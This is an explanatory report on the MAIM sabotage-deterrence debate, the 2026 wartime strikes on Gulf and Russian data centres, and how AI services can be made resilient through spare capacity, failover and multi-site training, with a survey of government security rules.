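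### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

A state that fears sabotage has an incentive to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting them would take a lot of time and make a project less competitive. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because they expect a secret, heavily defended project to cause panic.

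The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences, partly so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. But missile defences have few civilian uses, whereas a backup data centre that could rescue a military project could also keep a chatbot running after a fire. A government would therefore find it hard to ban military backups without banning civilian ones too.

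Others at RAND want to make AI infrastructure less vulnerable. Mazarr proposes hiding and dispersing it, adding spare capacity, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. A rival has less reason to launch an attack that would achieve little. But the rival would also lose its means of stopping a project that had become dangerous, and promises of restraint may not reassure it.

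Setting the right level of security for a project would also be difficult. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to spy on the project and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, prefer an internationally coordinated halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under the threat of sabotage than in an American race for dominance, but the risk of war as high in both.

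### Why the nuclear comparison is misleading

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither attacks because it would gain nothing. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. The table shows five of the seven.

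| Condition | Nuclear attack | Race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | missiles have been launched | AI improves gradually |
| Warning in time | the missiles are visible in flight | the project may be hidden |
| A known culprit | usually obvious | AI could imitate another state's hackers |
| The means to respond survive | very likely | uncertain |
| The response works | very likely | it may only cause a delay |

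Hendrycks and Khoja object that this tests MAIM by the wrong standard. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project before it is complete rather than retaliating after an attack, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike or know who launched one. They compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

This answers only part of the criticism. A state that acts in advance depends even more on good warning and an effective attack, because it has to recognise a danger that hasn't yet arisen. The comparison with Iran is also favourable to the argument, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

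The incentive to hold back is weaker as well. Mazarr and his colleagues argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going. Let V be what a state gains if its project succeeds, C the extra cost of being attacked and p the chance that the attack stops the project, with gains and costs measured against holding back. The threat deters a state that weighs the average outcome only if:

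p × C > (1 − p) × V

If V is ten times C, the attack must have more than a 91% chance of success. If being attacked causes no extra loss, no chance below 100% is enough.

The RAND objection is slightly overstated, because a state that holds back can use its chips for something else, while a state that is attacked may lose them. Cautious leaders might also give up at a lower probability than the formula requires. But V is enormous if leaders believe that superintelligence would bring permanent security or world dominance. Abecassis concludes that the attacker would probably have to threaten more than the AI project, perhaps even general hostilities. That would strengthen the threat but also make war more likely.

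### The temptation to strike early

A state that waits gets better information about its rival's project but may lose the chance to stop it. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of success today but only 40% in a year, because the rival is moving its chips to protected sites. A state that expects to have to attack eventually then has a strong reason to attack now, on weaker evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it could easily misread what it sees.

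Even a limited attack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage an American project would not be credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself and think MAIM would reduce them. They want states to discuss red lines in advance, allow inspections and agree on an escalation ladder that starts with minor sabotage and moves to more severe actions only if the rival carries on. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

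Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states could attack each other's projects even if no one had proposed a theory for doing so. But they also hope governments will become more accepting of sabotage, which could make states more likely to attack projects they have misjudged. An escalation ladder also has a practical drawback, since the victim can learn from each minor attack which weakness to fix before the next one. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, threatening its AI projects could help start the race.

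### What the 2026 attacks add

By August 2026, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including one of Iran's, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026). None of that year's known wartime strikes was aimed at a frontier training project. The Intercept (2026) describes Iran's first strikes as retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing. When Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again in July, it said that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the strikes as a way to pressure America's Gulf allies, use up their air defences and impose economic costs.

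Armies may have more reason to attack the AI a rival is using than the AI it is still developing. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expects states at war to attack the distant data centres that help control an enemy's drones. Such an attack may need to disable a system for only a few days, whereas MAIM requires a delay long enough to change who wins the race.

The wars strengthened the evidence that data centres are easy to damage, at least for a state with drones or missiles. An insurance executive told Goldman that owners can do little to harden such a building against bombs. Sites in the Gulf stayed out of service for months, so the long recovery in the Gladstone estimate looks plausible for a single building.

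They gave much less evidence that damage would stop a project. Yandex began restoring its assistant within about a day, but a giant training run would be harder to move. Nobody has yet seen how long a leading developer would need to resume training after losing its largest cluster.

The attacks also show that nuclear weapons don't always protect data centres. Ukraine hit Yandex's sites inside Russia, and Iran hit American companies' sites abroad, without a nuclear response. But these countries were already at war for other reasons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would start a war to stop an AI project.

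Iran's threats against Stargate UAE are the closest example of how the owner of a large AI project might react to the threat of sabotage. They weren't a real test of MAIM, because Iran hadn't offered to spare the site if the UAE gave up AI. But the UAE reportedly looked for ways to disperse and protect the project in response, and a government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence would have even more reason to do so.

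## What makes an AI service harder to disable, and what does it cost?

Spare capacity at another site does more to keep a service running than fortifying the first one. MiroHost, a hosting company that lost its Kyiv building to a strike in September 2026, had reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian sites. Interfax-Ukraine's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* (2026), which relays an article from *Scientific American*, reports that the strike affected only about one customer in 20. But websites run on ordinary servers, which are fairly easy to rent. An AI company would have to reserve accelerators that it could otherwise use to earn money or train its next model.

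### How much spare capacity is enough?

A service with k equal sites can survive the loss of any one only if the other k − 1 can carry the whole load. Its total capacity must therefore be k/(k − 1) times what it normally uses, or k/(k − 2) times to survive the loss of two.

| Equal sites | Capacity needed to survive losing one | To survive losing two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times normal use | impossible |
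| 3 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 5 | 1.25 times | 1.67 times |
| 10 | 1.11 times | 1.25 times |

Stargate UAE is planned to cost $30 billion for a gigawatt. At that price, the spare capacity needed to keep a one-gigawatt service running after the loss of any one site would cost $30 billion with two equal sites and $7.5 billion with five. The saving would be smaller in practice, because each site also needs its own staff, network links and grid connection.

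The American Security Project describes full duplication of power, cooling and AI hardware, known as 2N, as the standard for a fault-tolerant data centre. A single fire can still destroy both sets if they are in one building, so the think tank also wants backups hundreds of miles away. Five separate sites with a combined 1.25 times the normal capacity would keep the service running through such a fire with less hardware than 2N.

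Keeping a fifth of a $2 billion site idle wastes $80 million a year if the site lasts five years. Companies can avoid most of this waste by using the spare capacity for research that they can interrupt. If Anthropic spread its research and user-facing work evenly across its sites, it could probably lose half its capacity and still serve everybody, assuming its spending reflects how it divides capacity between the two. The research machines would still need the right software, a copy of the weights and access to users' accounts before the failure.

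Waiting until after an attack to rent replacement capacity is a poor plan for a large AI service, because only about 1% of data-centre capacity is available, according to the American Security Project. Most AWS customers hit by the strikes in the Gulf restarted in other regions, according to an AWS notice quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, but most of them probably didn't need thousands of accelerators.

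### Where can the spare copy be?

A chatbot's users hardly notice an extra 50 milliseconds, but that delay might be a problem for its account database. If the database waits for a distant copy to confirm every change, each change takes about 1 millisecond longer when the copy is 100 kilometres away and about 50 milliseconds longer when it is 5,000 kilometres away. The operator can avoid the wait by letting the copy lag behind, but then a sudden failure destroys the most recent changes. Many services could accept losing a few seconds of conversation more easily than a few seconds of payments.

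Some countries also require certain data to stay within their borders. AWS has only one region in the UAE and one in Bahrain, so a customer required to keep its data in either country couldn't use another AWS region as a backup. Ukraine had similar rules for some government data until about a week before the Russian invasion of 2022, when its parliament relaxed them so that ministries could copy their records abroad. These rules mostly cover personal data, so an AI company can usually keep a spare copy of its model weights in another country even if it can't keep user accounts there.

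### Failover with nothing to start

Engineers at AWS call a system statically stable if it keeps working when something it depends on fails. For example, a service that needs six servers can run three in each of three zones, so that six are still running if one zone fails. This costs 50% more than running two in each zone, consistent with the formula for three sites. With only two in each zone, the service would have to start two more after a failure, and it would depend on the control plane to do so while many other customers were also requesting servers.

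The service also has to redirect users without the control plane. Load balancers can do this if they check the servers' health themselves and store the last working configuration locally. These checks need limits, because automatic failover can take healthy machines out of service, as it did at AWS in October 2025.

In 2018, Netflix cut the time it needed to move its users out of a cloud region from about 45 minutes to under 10, mainly by keeping servers ready in the other regions. To do the same, an AI service would have to keep accelerators ready with the model already loaded. Practice also makes failover faster, but Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that companies have had few real opportunities to practise it. Operators may hesitate to run drills because a badly planned one can cause an outage.

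### Several clouds and several kinds of chip

A second cloud provider protects against faults that spread through all of the first one's regions. A company that divides its work equally between two clouds needs twice the capacity it normally uses to maintain full service if either fails. Without that spare capacity, it would still keep half its service.

Using several kinds of chip also protects a service against a design flaw or shortage affecting one of them. But engineers have to adapt and test the model's software for each kind, which creates more chances for mistakes. In August 2025, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's TPU servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic also found that a fault in the software that translates its programs for TPUs sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word. A company with one kind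 of chip would have less to test, but a fault like this could affect all its users.

### A worse answer instead of none

A service that loses capacity can send some requests to a smaller model. Let c be the share of capacity that remains, and r the computing that the small model needs per answer, as a fraction of what the large one needs. If the service was full before the failure, it can still answer everyone by moving this share of requests to the small model:

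s = (1 − c) ÷ (1 − r)

If a fully loaded service loses half its capacity, it can still answer every request by moving about 56% of them (0.5 ÷ 0.9) to a small model that needs a tenth of the computing. If only a fifth of the capacity remains, the share rises to 89%. Many users with easy questions might not notice, but a programmer in the middle of a difficult task probably would. OpenAI's ChatGPT already did something similar in 2025, moving free users to a smaller model once they had used up their allowance.

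A model that runs on the customer's own computer still works when the developer's login fails, because it needs neither the developer's accounts nor an internet connection. A smaller model behind the same login would be unavailable too. In 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a model that runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A clinic could use a model like that to draft letters during an outage, if someone had already installed it and checked that it was good enough. It would be a poor substitute for an agent that works through a company's online files.

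### Sharing spare transformers

A power transformer that takes two and a half years to replace is worth storing as a spare, because it will still be useful in ten years. Spare accelerators are a worse investment because newer ones soon make them obsolete.

Owners can save money by sharing spares, as many American utilities have done since 2006. Suppose 20 sites use the same type of transformer and each site has a 1% chance per year of losing one. If a replacement takes 2.5 years to arrive, an average of 20 × 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.5 transformers will be on order at any time. If the owners share two spares instead of buying one for each site, at least one site will be without a replacement only about 1.4% of the time.

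This assumes that the failures are independent. An attacker who damaged five transformers in a night would leave three sites waiting for replacements. The pool also works only if the sites use the same design. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators are building their own substations, and they may choose different designs.

### Nets, screens and bunkers

Most data-centre security standards deal with keeping intruders out of the building, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told *Scientific American*. Protection against drones is newer. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggests screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and netting to hinder aerial reconnaissance. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of an approaching drone, but aviation law usually forbids data-centre owners to jam it or shoot it down without official permission. Jamming may not work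 on some newer drones, because they don't transmit control signals.

Russia has gone furthest in telling owners what to build. In October 2026, its digital ministry approved recommendations that divide important data centres into three categories, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*. The top category covers sites whose damage would disrupt the government for at least an hour. The ministry recommends that owners put top-category sites still under construction underground or in bunkers. It recommends making existing sites harder to see from the air and adding several layers of barriers. The measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10%.

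A Russian investor quoted in TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026) says the expense is justified because nets, sensors and backup connections add 5 to 10% to the cost of a site, whereas a strike can destroy 87% of its value and stop it for months. On those figures, protection that costs 5% pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a strike succeeding during the site's life by at least 5 ÷ 87 ≈ 6 percentage points. At 10%, the threshold is about 11 points. A reduction that large seems plausible near Moscow but unlikely in Iowa, where the chance of a drone strike is probably already well below 6%.

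Nobody seems to have published how often the nets work. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft concedes that many such defences can't guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Sberbank said its services ran normally after drones hit its data centre in Balakovo in October, but this is weak evidence of good protection because the site was apparently still under construction.

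Bunkers are a poor way to protect AI data centers. A site that uses a gigawatt of power has to get rid of a gigawatt of heat, so it must keep much of its cooling equipment at the surface, where a drone can reach it.

### Training in several places at once

Spreading a training run over distant sites doesn't automatically protect it. Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously across several data centres in 2023. In synchronous training, losing one site stalls the others unless the software can continue without it.

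Training across several sites is harder to disable when the sites synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange and average their changes. If one site is lost, the others can continue training. In tests with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo performed as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less, but the models had at most a few hundred million parameters.

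In a larger test in 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents that joined and left during the run. Its chips spent 83 to 96% of their time computing, with the lowest figure when the machines were furthest apart. At those rates, 100 days of computing would take about 104 to 120 days. If a run had five equal sites and lost one with 40 days to go, the other four could finish in about 50 days. But Prime Intellect used only about a hundred GPUs at a time, so its overhead may not predict that of a run with hundreds of thousands.

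### Why do companies keep building giant sites?

A single large site needs one grid connection, one set of permits and one construction team, and it keeps the links between chips short. Developers also have little choice about where to build. The American Security Project reports that 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 had stalled in May 2026. A company racing its competitors will probably take the first large site with power, even if five smaller ones would be safer.

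Data centres also cluster near one another. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) reports that about half of the more than 2,500 data centres in the United States in April 2024 were in northern Virginia, northern California and Dallas, because operators wanted short delays. New training sites are often in more remote places with more power. At a British discussion reported in Prospect's *Right infrastructure, right place*, one speaker said the cluster in Slough, west of London, grew because customers want to be near other customers.

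The operator also doesn't bear the whole loss from an outage. Suppose an outage would cost the operator $50 million and its users $500 million, and there is a 10% chance of one each year. A backup that would prevent it costs $20 million a year. The backup would prevent an average of $55 million in losses a year, but only $5 million of that would be the operator's, so the operator doesn't buy it.

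*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a 2025 report from the American think tank IAPS, uses this reasoning to explain why companies underinvest in protection against cyber breaches. The reasoning probably applies less strongly to outages, because users notice them at once and can punish the company by leaving, though only if a competitor has the capacity to serve them.

### What should governments require?

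American Security Project wants a critical infrastructure sector for AI data centres. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would also include model developers and chipmakers. Either version would put one agency in charge of the sector. The broader definition fits the problem better, because a login failure at a developer can stop a service while every data centre is working.

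In 2024, the government rejected similar requests to create sectors for space and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no adequate regulator and has risks of its own, such as poisoned training data and many products built on one model. This argument is fair for models but weaker for outages, most of which start in power, communications or cloud software, which existing sectors already cover. A designation also achieves little if the agency lacks staff. CISA had begun to study how a data-centre failure could spread to hospitals and other sectors, but a government shutdown stopped the work in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government.

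Incident reporting would be cheaper. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it thought the intruder was acting alone. If companies had to report incidents and near misses, the government could warn others about the methods used. Companies object to overlapping deadlines. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that a publicly traded defence contractor may have to send separate reports to the Pentagon and the financial regulator. Industry and members of Congress have also complained that the planned American rule covers too many organisations.

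Design-stage red-teaming means asking people to look for weaknesses in the plans before construction begins. IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to add later, and that some features can't be added later at all. For example, moving two power feeds apart costs almost nothing on a drawing but requires digging once the building is finished. The objection is that a review could delay the site. A one-month delay to a $2 billion site would lose the owner about $33 million of use, assuming the five-year lifetime above. A review done during the wait for a grid connection might add no delay. The review would also produce a list of the site's weak points, which the owner would have to keep from leaking.

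IAPS also wants governments to identify which key components come from China and move their production to more trusted places. In October 2026, attackers showed why control equipment matters when they took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and spoiled the stock, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). The law firm advises developers to check where equipment was made before buying it, but doesn't attribute the French attack to the controllers' origin. American Security Project finds that only a few companies supply power and cooling controls, so excluding Chinese suppliers could worsen shortages. Doing so might help buyers avoid a hidden flaw but leave the whole industry dependent on a single supplier.

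The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps would take at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences by 2030. The $500 billion would pay mostly for growth, and new capacity can serve as a backup only if its owners don't fill it with work that can't be interrupted. There is no agreement on who should pay for the computing or the defences. Lee favours incentives for operators. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece, points out that local police will respond to emergencies at data centres, and asks the industry to help them plan and train.

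### What have governments adopted?

By late 2026, governments had adopted more rules about reporting and protecting sites than about spare capacity.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | reports of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 | under White House review in November 2026 |
| Britain | data centres count as critical national infrastructure | since September 2024 |
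| European Union | security duties for cloud and data-centre companies, with a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | under the NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024 |
| Russia | the state may temporarily take over critical infrastructure that its operator fails to protect | decree signed in August 2026 |

The American rule was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). It will probably take effect in early 2027 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). It will generally apply to any company in the 16 existing sectors that isn't a small business. Those sectors include information technology, so large AI companies may have to report incidents even without a sector of their own.

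Many outages will fall outside the rule, however, because it covers only events that endanger a system "without lawful authority". OpenAI's faulty update of 25 July 2026 would probably not count, since the people and programs that installed it had permission. The European rules also cover accidents.

The United States still had no critical-infrastructure sector for AI or data centres in October, and in April the Trump administration had signalled no new security requirements for them. Britain introduced a bill in November 2025 to make larger data centres meet cyber-security standards and report incidents. Outside finance, none of these measures seems to require an AI company to show that its service would survive the loss of its largest site.
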